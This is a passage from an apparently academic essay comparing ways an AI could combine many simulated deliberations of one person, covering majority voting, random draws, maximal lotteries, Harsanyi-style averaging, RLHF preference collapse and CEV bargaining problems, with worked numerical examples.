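These questions have answers that an expert can check. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (*Consensus is Not Verification*, 2026) studied cases where the AI cannot easily check the answer. They asked five open models yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, 25 times each. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting, and none consistently beat a single answer. On future events, all five did no better than chance.

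The main reason was that the models' errors were correlated. Increasing sampling randomness changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Different models even tended to pick the same letter when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Each question set had only 35 to 100 questions, so the study could have missed modest gains. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which reports the same finding, recommends looking up evidence or asking a human rather than polling more models.

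Using different voters can make errors less correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes one answer from each of several independently trained models. An AI could likewise simulate Ana with several different programs. This might cancel some of the programs' mistakes, but because they would all simulate the same Ana, they could still share hers.

Ana's bequest is more like the questions whose answers a model can't check than like the maths problems. It is worse in one respect, because it has no answer key like the one the researchers used to find out that voting had failed.

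### My Favourite Theory

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. The rule is to follow the theory you think most likely to be true. Its critics named it "My Favourite Theory", and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014.

The main argument for following your favourite theory is that you don't have to compare how strongly different theories favour or oppose an action. Suppose you are deciding whether to tell a lie that would make several people slightly happier. On one theory, the happiness is a small gain, and on another, the lie is a serious wrong. To weigh the gain against the wrong, you would need a common scale, and neither theory provides one. To follow your favourite theory, you only need to know which one you find more plausible. The mode rule has the same advantage, since it works even if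 a score of 70 means something different in each of Ana's runs.

The disadvantage is that a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Yudkowsky rejected simple majority voting among people partly for this reason. In his proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

Strictly, the mode rule is closer to a variant called My Favourite Option, which selects the act most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. Ana's hospital wins either way, because all 40 runs that favour it have identical scores. Over a series of decisions, however, the two approaches can give different results. Suppose Ana's runs fall into three equal groups and the AI has three proposals. Each proposal gives 1 point to each of two groups and takes 3 points from the remaining group, which is different each time. Two thirds of the runs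 favour each proposal, so under the mode rule the AI carries out all three. Every group ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 points, so doing nothing would have scored better in every run. If the AI had followed one group throughout, it would have carried out two proposals and that group would have gained 2 points.

### Splitting the hospital

The hospital wins under the mode rule only because the 60 runs that put it last split between the forest and the school. In a two-way choice, it would lose 60 to 40 to either of them. Adding the school to the list therefore changes the winner from the forest to the hospital, even though the school itself doesn't win.

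The hospital can lose just as arbitrarily. Suppose the AI lists two hospital plans that differ only in which side of the road the building stands on, and the 40 hospital runs split equally between them. Each plan then gets 20 runs, so the forest wins with 35. The forest also wins if one plan gets 34 runs and the other gets 6. Near-copies of the hospital can therefore make it lose under the mode rule, whereas under the Luce rule they gave hospitals too large a share of the choices.

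An obvious remedy is to group similar options and vote in stages, but then the result depends on the grouping. Each of Ana's three projects can win with the same hundred runs:

| How the AI arranges the vote | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital, forest or school | Hospital wins with 40 runs |
| Two hospital plans, forest or school | Forest wins with 35 runs, against 20, 20 and 25 |
| Building or forest, then which building | Building wins 65 to 35, then school beats hospital 60 to 40 |

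In a real deliberation, the AI might not have a list of possible conclusions. One run could end with a page about a small clinic for mothers, and another with a page about a general hospital that has a maternity ward. The AI would have to decide whether these are the same conclusion before it could count them. Self-consistency has the same problem. Wang and colleagues limited it to questions with a fixed set of answers, and *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that the method is hard to apply to open-ended text.

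My Favourite Theory faces a similar objection, because someone who finds utilitarianism most plausible may divide their credence among a dozen kinds of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain that they will never differ on what you should do. By that standard, Ana's two hospital plans count separately because the AI can't build on both sides of the road, so the forest is still the most common conclusion.

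### The ranking closest to all the runs

If the AI records how each run ranks all three projects, it can also summarise the runs by their most common full ranking, which is hospital, school, forest, shared by 40 runs. Or it can use the most central ranking, the one that differs least from all the runs together. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a way to measure this difference in 1959. For each candidate ranking, it is the number of pairs of projects that a run puts in the opposite order, added up over all the runs.

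| Candidate ranking | Disagreements with the 100 runs |
|---|---|
| School, forest, hospital | 115 |
| School, hospital, forest | 135 |
| Forest, school, hospital | 145 |
| Hospital, school, forest | 155 |
| Forest, hospital, school | 165 |
| Hospital, forest, school | 185 |

For example, the top ranking puts the school above the forest, and 35 runs reverse that order. It also puts both the school and the forest above the hospital, and 40 runs reverse each of those orders, for a total of 115 disagreements. The most central ranking therefore puts the school first and the hospital last, even though only 25 runs produced it.

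*The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, the notes for Harvard CS 1360 (2026), gives the now accepted reading of Condorcet's voting proposal, which is to choose the ranking that would make the observed pairwise results most likely. Suppose there is one true ranking, each run orders each pair of projects correctly with probability 0.6, and errors are independent. Each time a ranking disagrees with a run about a pair, the results become less likely under that ranking by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The ranking with the school first has 40 fewer disagreements than the most common full ranking, so it makes the results about 11 million times more likely (1.5 to the power of 40). On these assumptions, the mode rule gives the wrong answer.

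But that figure relies on a model that doesn't fit Ana well. If her runs were noisy readings of the ranking school, forest, hospital, that ranking should be the most common, but in her table it is the least common of the three that occur.

The central ranking has a second justification, which doesn't assume that a true ranking exists. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, the economist Peyton Young distinguishes two reasons for combining people's views: to find a fair compromise between different values, or to find the correct answer despite mistakes. Young shows that under suitable conditions both lead to the same method. An AI could therefore use the central ranking without first deciding whether Ana's runs differ because of errors or because of real changes in what she wants.

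*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, by Apesteguia and Ballester, develops a related measure, the swaps index, for a person whose choices are inconsistent. For each choice the person made, the index counts how many of the available options rank above the chosen one in a candidate ranking. The best ranking is the one with the lowest total. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this method recovers a person's true preference under many models of noisy choice.

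For Ana, the result depends on which choices the AI enters into the index. With her choices from each pair of projects, the totals match the table above and the school comes first. If the AI records only each run's favourite from the full list, the best ranking follows the order of votes, which is hospital, forest, school. Its total is 85, against 115 for the ranking that starts with the school. An AI that saves only each run's conclusion therefore loses the information that favours the school.

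### What a defender can say for the hospital

A defender of the mode rule could argue that only a run's conclusion is reliable. A simulated Ana may spend weeks settling on the hospital and then take only a minute to rank the two options she rejected, but the pairwise results give both judgments equal weight. This is a good reason to distrust hasty rankings, but the AI can fix the problem by having each run consider every pair carefully.

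The 60 runs that put the hospital last might also share a mistake. Perhaps they never came across the local waiting times, and the 40 hospital runs did. The hospital would then be the right choice, and all the pairwise majorities against it would be worthless. The AI can't tell this from the vote counts, so if it suspects such a mistake, it would do better to give every run the waiting times and simulate again.

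Another complaint is that the central ranking can lead the AI to choose an option that no run ranked first. If a third of Ana's runs favoured the hospital, a third the forest and a third a library, and all of them put the school second, the most central ranking would start with the school. Someone who thinks the AI should act on a decision Ana might really have reached will find this strange. But two thirds of her runs would choose the school if the only alternative were the hospital, and the same is true for the forest and the library.

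The main attraction of My Favourite Theory is that it avoids comparisons of intensity. That gives the mode rule no advantage here over the central ranking, which also uses only the order in which each run puts the options.

The two methods always agree when there are only two options. With more options, they agree whenever one is the favourite in more than half the runs. That option beats each rival head-to-head and comes first in the most central ranking, and splitting or merging its rivals doesn't change this. Splitting the option itself into near-copies can change the result, so the AI should merge them before counting.

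Following the majority still doesn't protect Ana from an error that most runs share, so the mode rule is safest when she can check the answer afterwards and a mistake does little harm. One example is which of two routes home she would take if she knew today's train times. The right answer doesn't depend on how she reflects, and if most of her runs get it wrong, she loses ten minutes.

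## Picking one deliberation at random

Under the sampling rule, the AI acts on one run drawn at random. This is a poor method if each run is an imperfect attempt to find one right answer. In the jury example, a majority of 101 runs was right 98% of the time, but a single run was right only 60% of the time. An AI that drew one run to decide which box to hand Fred would sometimes hand him the empty one because that simulated Fred had made a mistake. The rule makes more sense under the random utility view, in which none of Ana's runs is wrong.

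### The case for a random draw

Suppose Ana had researched the projects herself. She would have deliberated once, and if the simulator is accurate, she would have had a 40% chance of choosing the hospital. The sampling rule gives the hospital the same chance, so the AI saves Ana the work of deliberating without changing the odds. Under the mode rule, the AI would raise the hospital's chance to 100%, and Ana could fairly ask what entitled it to do that.

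If a thousand donors had the same table as Ana, the AI would fund a thousand hospitals under the mode rule. Their own reflection would have led to about 400 hospitals, 350 forests and 250 schools, and the sampling rule would preserve that variety. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if developers train several chatbot models on different groups' preferences and draw one at random for each use, the answers stay as diverse as the population.

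A random draw also doesn't require the AI to decide which conclusions are the same, as counting votes does, or to compare scores between runs. Small changes in the shares have only small effects. If the hospital fell from 40 runs to 37 and the forest rose from 35 to 38, the mode rule would switch from the hospital to the forest, but under the sampling rule each one's probability would change by only three percentage points.

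To follow the sampling rule, the AI only needs to simulate Ana's reflection once, with a random seed, and do what the simulated Ana concludes. An AI that does this is following the rule even if its designers never thought of it as a lottery.

Someone who wanted the school and could secretly rerun the AI with ten different seeds would have a 94% chance of getting it at least once. To prevent this, the designers could take the seed from a public lottery that hasn't happened yet and commit to the first result.

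### Gibbard's theorem

When the voters are people, economists call the sampling rule random dictatorship. It picks a voter at random and does what that voter wants. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considered voting schemes in which each voter ranks the options without ties and the rankings determine a probability for each option. Gibbard worked out which of these schemes are strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever raise their own expected utility by submitting a false ranking.

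Gibbard proved that in any strategy-proof scheme, chance selects either a single voter, whose ballot alone then counts, or a pair of options, one of which must win. If there are at least three options, and an option never wins when every voter prefers the same alternative to it, the scheme must be a random dictatorship, though some voters may be more likely to be picked than others. If it also treats all voters alike, it must be the sampling rule.

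A random draw gives voters no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. Under the mode rule, voters can gain by lying. Ana's 25 school runs rank the forest second and the hospital last. If six of them named the forest instead of the school, the forest would beat the hospital 41 to 40, and those six would get their second choice rather than their last.

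Extrapolation is supposed to give Ana more true knowledge, and she might learn that she is one of a hundred simulations whose conclusions the AI will count. A simulated Ana who wanted the school would then have a reason to lie and say "forest", which would give the AI a false picture of what she wants. The designers could hide the counting from her, but then she would be deliberating with less than full information, whereas under the sampling rule they can tell her everything.

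Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover manipulation by outsiders. If a construction company slips a misleading argument for the hospital into the material Ana reads, the simulated Anas it persuades sincerely want the hospital, so they aren't lying about their preferences. Under the sampling rule, winning over six runs raises the hospital's chance of being chosen by six percentage points. Under the mode rule, those six runs might decide the outcome or change nothing, depending on how close the vote was. A random draw therefore limits the effect of a small amount of manipulation but never eliminates it.

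Gibbard thought that drawing a ballot from a hat was an unattractive way to decide, and that his theorem showed how much a community would have to give up to get rid of strategic voting. Later work has looked for ways to give up less. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies schemes that only have to discourage lying by voters with certain utility functions. If those voters include some who are almost indifferent between their first and second choices, no scheme that avoids unanimously rejected options can be much more decisive than an equal lottery over voters.

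Ties cause a further problem. If the run that the AI draws rates two hospital sites equally, the AI can draw a second run to choose between them, and still no run can gain by misreporting its preferences. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) concludes that no way of handling ties keeps both the strategy-proofness and the full efficiency that random dictatorship has when there are no ties.

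### A lottery built from majorities

Another kind of lottery uses each run's whole ranking. Peter Fishburn proposed it in 1984 under the name of maximal lotteries, and others discovered it independently. For each pair of options x and y, let M(x, y) be the number of runs that prefer x to y minus the number that prefer y to x. Ana's margins are:

| | Against hospital | Against forest | Against school |
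|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Forest | +20 | 0 | −30 |
| School | +20 | +30 | 0 |

A lottery that gives each option x the probability p(x) is maximal if, for every option y,

sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x ≥ 0

A lottery passes if no option beats it on average. If Ana's lottery gives the school 100%, the three sums are +20, +30 and 0, so it passes. Any lottery that gives some probability to the hospital or the forest has a negative sum against the school, so it fails. The maximal lottery therefore funds the school for certain. Like the sampling rule, it ignores how strong the preferences are, but it chooses the project that the sampling rule is least likely to pick.

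Maximal lotteries involve chance only when no option beats or ties with every other. Suppose Ana's runs had ranked the projects like this instead:

- 40 runs: hospital, forest, school
- 35 runs: forest, school, hospital
- 25 runs: school, hospital, forest

The hospital would beat the forest 65 to 35, the forest would beat the school 75 to 25, and the school would beat the hospital 60 to 40. Whichever project the AI picked, most runs would prefer one of the others. The maximal lottery here is 50% hospital, 20% forest and 30% school. Against the hospital, the forest loses by 30 points and the school wins by 20, so the lottery's average margin is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0. Its average margins against the forest and the school are also zero. The sampling rule would still pick the hospital 40% of the time, the forest 35% and the school 25%.

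In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency means that if two batches of runs lead to the same lottery, pooling them leads to it too. Composition-consistency concerns options that every run ranks next to each other, such as two versions of the hospital. Adding a second version must not change the chances of the forest or the school, and the two versions must split the hospital's chance in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

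The sampling rule is population-consistent, and adding a second hospital doesn't affect the other projects' chances. It fails only the requirement about dividing the hospital's share. Suppose the 40 hospital runs rank the site north of the river first, while the other 60 rank both hospital sites last but prefer the one south of it. In a choice between the two sites alone, the rule gives the north site 40% and the south site 60%. With all the projects on the list, the north site still gets 40%, but the south site gets nothing. This may not be a fault, because runs that rank the hospital last arguably shouldn't help decide where it goes.

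The mode rule fails more seriously, since splitting the hospital can make the forest win. Brandl and Brandt (2026) show in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that no rule without a lottery can be population-consistent and also keep near-copies from affecting the other options. For instance, the most central ranking always starts with the option that beats every other, if there is one, and rules that always pick such an option can't be population-consistent unless they use lotteries.

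Brandl and colleagues say maximal lotteries have the advantage of rarely involving chance, since most real elections have an option that beats every other. In one set of simulated elections with 15 voters, such an option existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% with 50. It is unknown whether one person's reflections would behave like an electorate, and an open-ended deliberation could easily produce 50 different proposals.

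### Preference collapse in language models

Developers of chatbots face a similar choice between the most popular answer and a random draw. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each response y a score r(y). They generally assume the Luce rule, with weight exp(r(y)). They then adjust the chatbot's policy, meaning the probability π(y) that it gives each response, to increase the average reward.

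*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher. If training only maximises reward, the chatbot will give that response every time. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences.

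In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually its own policy before this stage of training. They maximise

sum of π(y)r(y) − β × sum of π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved, and β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so we attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative for each π(y) to zero:

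r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

Only the first two terms depend on y, so ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / (sum of π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β) over all z)

In Ana's case, suppose the reference policy gives each project a probability of one third, and the rewards are ln 0.40, ln 0.35 and ln 0.25. The resulting probability of each project is then proportional to its Luce weight raised to the power 1/β.

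| Strength of the penalty | Hospital | Forest | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 34.0% | 33.6% | 32.4% |
| β = 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 78.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The policy reproduces the shares exactly at strength 1, as the sampling rule does, and is close to the mode rule at strength 0.1. Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference-matching if it gives each response its Luce share.

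A real chatbot's reference policy is never uniform. If it gave the hospital 60%, the forest 30% and the school 10%, training at strength 1 would change these to about 65%, 28% and 7%, even with perfectly accurate rewards. In the two small language models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the reference policy often gave almost all the probability to one of two responses, while the reward model split the probability much more evenly.

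To find a penalty that always gives matching, they replaced it with an unknown function R(π) and maximised the sum of π(y)(r(y) + R(π(y))). At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) has to be the same for every response. Matching requires r to equal ln π plus a constant. So the derivative of πR(π) must equal −ln π plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is, so the chatbot should maximise reward plus entropy, with no reference policy.

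When Xiao and colleagues tried this directly on OPT-1.3B, the model produced unreadable text. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and the entropy term rewards a model for giving them some probability. They then applied the entropy term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference policy. This reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B, compared with standard training.

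*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also treats alignment as learning a whole distribution, and warns that a policy can get a high reward even when its outputs have lost their variety. But a policy that matches the reward model doesn't necessarily match the person. Ana's runs violate the Luce rule, so a reward model trained on all her pairwise comparisons would give weights of about 25% to the hospital, 30% to the forest and 45% to the school. A preference-matching chatbot would then favour the school, which only a quarter of her runs chose.

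People may also prefer AI responses that they would never give themselves. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that training on preferences preserves the distribution of human responses only under a restrictive condition, and they found no consistent evidence that real preferences meet it. The more weight they gave to preferences, the less likely the model was to produce what humans had written. If an AI wants to act as Ana's reflection would have, it therefore needs to copy that reflection, because her ratings of an assistant's answers are a poor substitute.

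In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) train chatbots towards maximal lotteries. They give an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins the most pairwise comparisons in total, so standard training favours red, although most people's favourite is blue. They show that Nash learning from human feedback approximates the maximal lottery, which here always picks blue. In this method, the chatbot plays a game against another policy, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to its opponent's.

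Nash learning can't reproduce the sampling rule, though. If the Luce rule holds, the option with the largest weight beats every other option in a pairwise comparison, so the maximal lottery always selects it. With weights of 40, 35 and 25, the lottery would choose the hospital 100% of the time. Changing the payoffs doesn't solve this. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into payoffs can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches the target shares.

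### What the draw costs Ana

A lottery's expected score can't be higher than the score of its best option. Using the mean scores of Ana's three projects, the sampling rule has an expected score of 0.40 × 40 + 0.35 × 42.5 + 0.25 × 77.5 = 50.25, compared with 77.5 for always choosing the school.

A defender of the sampling rule won't be troubled by these averages, because they assume that scores from different runs are comparable. But the objection can do without that assumption. Here is how each group of runs would value the lottery by its own scores:

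| | The sampling rule's lottery | School for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hospital runs | 57.5 | 70 |
| 35 forest runs | 52.5 | 70 |
| 25 school runs | 35.5 | 100 |

Every run would rather have the safe option of the school than the lottery, so the AI would be taking a gamble for Ana that every version of her it consulted would reject. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, any strategy-proof scheme that rules out such lotteries must make one fixed voter a dictator. For Ana, that would mean always obeying the same run, say run 17.

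The result depends on the school being a good compromise. If it scored 10 instead of 70 in the 75 runs where it comes second, the lottery would score 42.5 in the hospital runs and 37.5 in the forest runs, beating the school in both. The sampling rule would then have a mean score of 39, against 42.5 for the best single project. So when the runs disagree, drawing one at random lowers the mean score only a little if there is no good compromise, but a lot if there is one.

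How often the AI makes the choice also matters. Brandl and colleagues suggest that lotteries suit frequent decisions, such as where a group of colleagues should have lunch, because good and bad luck even out, but Ana will make her bequest only once. They also point out that the probabilities can serve as shares of a budget. If Ana could split her money, the AI could give 40% to the hospital, 35% to the forest and 25% to the school without a draw, although a partly funded school may be of little use.

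Some people want the lottery itself, like Machina's parent with one sweet and two children. For others, the unpredictability of their own deliberation isn't a reason for the AI to choose at random. If Ana had deliberated herself and happened to choose the forest, she would at least have had reasons for choosing it. If the AI draws the forest, it can give her the reasons from that simulated deliberation, but it could have given her equally sincere reasons for the hospital if it had drawn that instead.

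### Decisions that have to fit together

Suppose the AI first has to buy land and then hire staff. The hospital needs a plot near the main road and some doctors, the forest needs a hillside and foresters, and the school needs a plot in the village and teachers. If the AI draws a new run for each decision, the chance that both draws favour the same project is

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

So the two decisions clash 65.5% of the time, and Ana may end up with a hillside and a team of doctors, a poor combination that no single run would have produced. With a third linked decision, the chance that at least two of them clash rises to about 88%.

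The AI can avoid this by drawing one run at the start and using it for every linked decision. It then has a 35% chance of both buying the hillside and hiring foresters, the same probability that the forest had before. If the run didn't cover some later question, the AI can resume the simulation and ask. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar method for chatbots. Developers fit a small set of reward models, each with consistent preferences, that together reproduce the population's pairwise choices. The chatbot draws one model for each conversation, so it stays consistent within that conversation while different conversations still reflect different views.

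It isn't always clear in advance which decisions are linked. A choice of land may affect Ana's taxes, which affect where she can afford to live. If the AI keeps one run for everything, a single draw determines how it acts for Ana for the rest of her life, including in ways she would have rejected in the other 99 runs. If it draws again every year, it may abandon a half-built school. The AI could instead redraw only when no project is under way, or when Ana has changed so much that the old run no longer represents her.

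### A rare run with terrible aims

Suppose that in one run out of a hundred, a strange argument convinces the simulated Ana that she should use the money to ruin her sister. The AI would ignore this run under the mode rule, but would have a 1% chance of acting on it under the sampling rule. If the AI makes a hundred independent draws over the years, each with the same 1% risk, it has a 63% chance of drawing such a run at least once. Drawing once and keeping that run throughout brings the risk back down to 1%, but if the AI draws such a run, all its actions will serve the aim of ruining her sister.

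Thomas Cederborg raised a related problem about whole populations in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In that version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), delegates for every person negotiate in a parliament over what the AI should do. They must bargain as if chance would settle the vote, so that even a tiny group would sometimes get its way. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible. The other delegates have to treat this as a real risk, so they agree to a lesser punishment for everyone in return for the fanatics' votes. They will accept a harsher punishment if the original threat is worse.

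Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's page on coherent extrapolated volition. In the note's example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, picking a dictator at random has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. Giving the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating hell is worth 0, so the majority would do better to accept that deal. Yudkowsky concluded that this is more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations.

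This concession is about bargaining between people, but under the sampling rule Ana's runs don't bargain, so a cruel run can't extract anything from the others. But the AI actually carries out the run it draws, whereas the delegates in the parliament only pretend that chance will decide. If designers let Ana's runs negotiate, with a random draw as the fallback, Yudkowsky's arithmetic would apply there too.

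Cruel aims may also be rarer in one person's runs than in a population. Among billions of people, some already want to hurt others, but if Ana is kind today, she would have to change during her reflection before she wanted to ruin her sister. Still, a flaw in the simulator or a single corrupting argument could produce cruel aims in many runs at once.

The most important difference concerns fairness. Leaving people out of a vote wrongs them, even if their views are horrible, so a designer of a parliament needs a very good reason to exclude the fanatics. The AI represents only Ana, and her runs aren't separate people with a right to be heard, so it can throw out a run without wronging her if she would disown its conclusion. This makes the problem easier to solve for one person, but it also weakens part of the case for the sampling rule, because the objection to erasing a minority is much stronger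 when the minority consists of people.

Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This would protect Ana's sister, but it might not protect Ana from a run in which she decides to give away everything she owns and live in misery, because both the preference and the approval would come from her. The AI could also ask Ana today for a list of things it must never do based on a single run, beginning with irreversible acts. Before the draw, it would remove any run that would require one of them. The odds of drawing the hospital, the forest and the school would hardly change.

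## Maximising the average across runs

In every run, Ana would rather have the school for certain than a random draw, and the AI funds the school under the averaging rule. The school has the highest mean score, 77.5, because it ranks second in 75 runs, with a score of 70, and first in the other 25.

### Uncertainty about what is good for Ana

Suppose one project really would be best for Ana, and the runs are the AI's evidence about which one. Then there is a 40% chance that the hospital is worth 100 to her and the forest nothing, a 35% chance that it is the other way round, and so on. The standard advice for acting under uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which for Ana means following the averaging rule.

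MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the same method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Their main argument is that it shouldn't matter what the uncertainty is about. If you don't know the thousandth digit of pi, an offer of a dollar if it is a 7 is worth ten cents to you, even though the digit is a fixed mathematical fact. In another example, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can feel or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

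Ana's runs may mix the same two kinds of doubt. In one run, she might favour the forest because she expects the hospital to treat few patients, and in another because she cares more about wildlife. An AI that maximises expected value can handle both in the same way.

MacAskill and colleagues also describe a case in which the best choice is certainly not the right one. Susan has three ways to use a medicine, and she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a lot or not at all. Option A is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose option B, which is slightly wrong either way, because A and C both risk a grave wrong. Ana's school is a similar hedge, because it is probably not the best project for her but is never far from the best.

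This argument assumes that there is a fact about what is good for Ana. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses the same formula without that assumption. Oesterheld defines the welfare of a physical structure, such as a pattern of cells in a simple simulated world, as

sum of P(u) × u(h) over all utility functions u

where h is the history of the world and P(u) is the probability that u is the structure's goal, given what the structure is like. Oesterheld accepts that no real utility function lies behind these probabilities, and treats the average as the closest thing to one. The school would then be worth 77.5 to Ana by definition. But a definition is no reason to prefer the mean to, say, the median.

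### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each individual's preferences and the judgment about what is good for the group must follow expected utility theory. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the group judgment must rank them equally. He proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

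Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can give a banana a score of 1 and a coconut a score of 0 on each person's scale. Ann scores an apple at a, and Bob scores a strawberry at s. On the group's scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob score w, and the reverse scores v. To find x, the group's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two coin tosses:

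- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both people are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the group judgment must rank them equally. The top toss is worth x/2. When Bob gets a coconut either way, the group judgment matches Ann's, so an apple for her is worth aw. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob is worth sv. The other toss is therefore worth (aw + sv)/2, so x = aw + sv.

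The theorem applies to Ana if we replace people with runs. If every run is indifferent between two lotteries over projects, the AI has no reason to prefer either, since the runs are its only guide to what she wants. It must then score projects by a weighted sum of the runs' scores or violate expected utility theory. One step of the proof doesn't carry over, because all the runs judge the same project, and the AI can't give one run a hospital and another a forest. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the original theorem holds even when outcomes can't be mixed in this way, but the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may fit.

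*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI that combines people's wishes other than by maximising an average risks making a choice that they all reject. The sampling rule has this fault in Ana's case. A commenter objected on grounds of fairness. Suppose one agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. An AI that must leave neither worse off than a fight would has to toss a coin, but in expected utility theory a coin toss is never better than both of its outcomes. The objection is much weaker for Ana's runs because they aren't separate people.

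*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that Harsanyi's formula also needs the parties to have the same beliefs. If one run expects the hospital to save 500 lives and another expects 50, their scores reflect those forecasts as well as their values. The AI should take only the values from each run and use its own forecasts, as it does in Ana's example, where it knows what each project would achieve.

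The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem's utility numbers may not measure how much anyone benefits, because they represent choices between lotteries. When a hospital run scores the school at 70, that simulated Ana is indifferent between the school for certain and a 70% chance of the hospital with a 30% chance of the forest. She may think the school is 70% as good as the hospital, or she may dislike gambling and think it is only 49% as good, with her utility being the square root of the benefit (0.7 is the square root of 0.49). If the simulated Ana in every run disliked gambling this much, the mean benefits would be about 62 for the school, 40 for the hospital and 37 for the forest. The school would still win, but the hospital would overtake the forest.

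The theorem also doesn't determine which weights the AI should use. Harsanyi accepted that the facts might not support comparisons between people, but argued that anyone who follows the axioms acts as if they were making such comparisons. An AI that gives each of Ana's runs a weight of 1/100 acts as if a point were worth the same in every run.

### The crowd within one person

Experiments suggest that averaging one person's answers to a factual question improves accuracy. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. Overall, the mean of the two guesses was more accurate than either the first guesses or the second. Steegen and colleagues found the same in a preregistered replication in 2014.

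Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true answer is 30 and someone guesses 20 and then 34, the mean is 27, which is closer than either guess. But if they guess 20 and then 24, the mean is 22, which is worse than the second guess. As with majority voting, averaging does not remove errors that all the guesses share. Suppose errors average to zero across people, but any two guesses by the same person have errors with a correlation of 0.6. Then even the mean of infinitely many guesses by one person has 60% of the average squared error of a single guess.

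An AI could use this result for the factual parts of Ana's deliberations. If her runs gave different estimates of how many patients the hospital would treat, their mean would probably be more accurate than a typical estimate, though looking up the answer would be better still.

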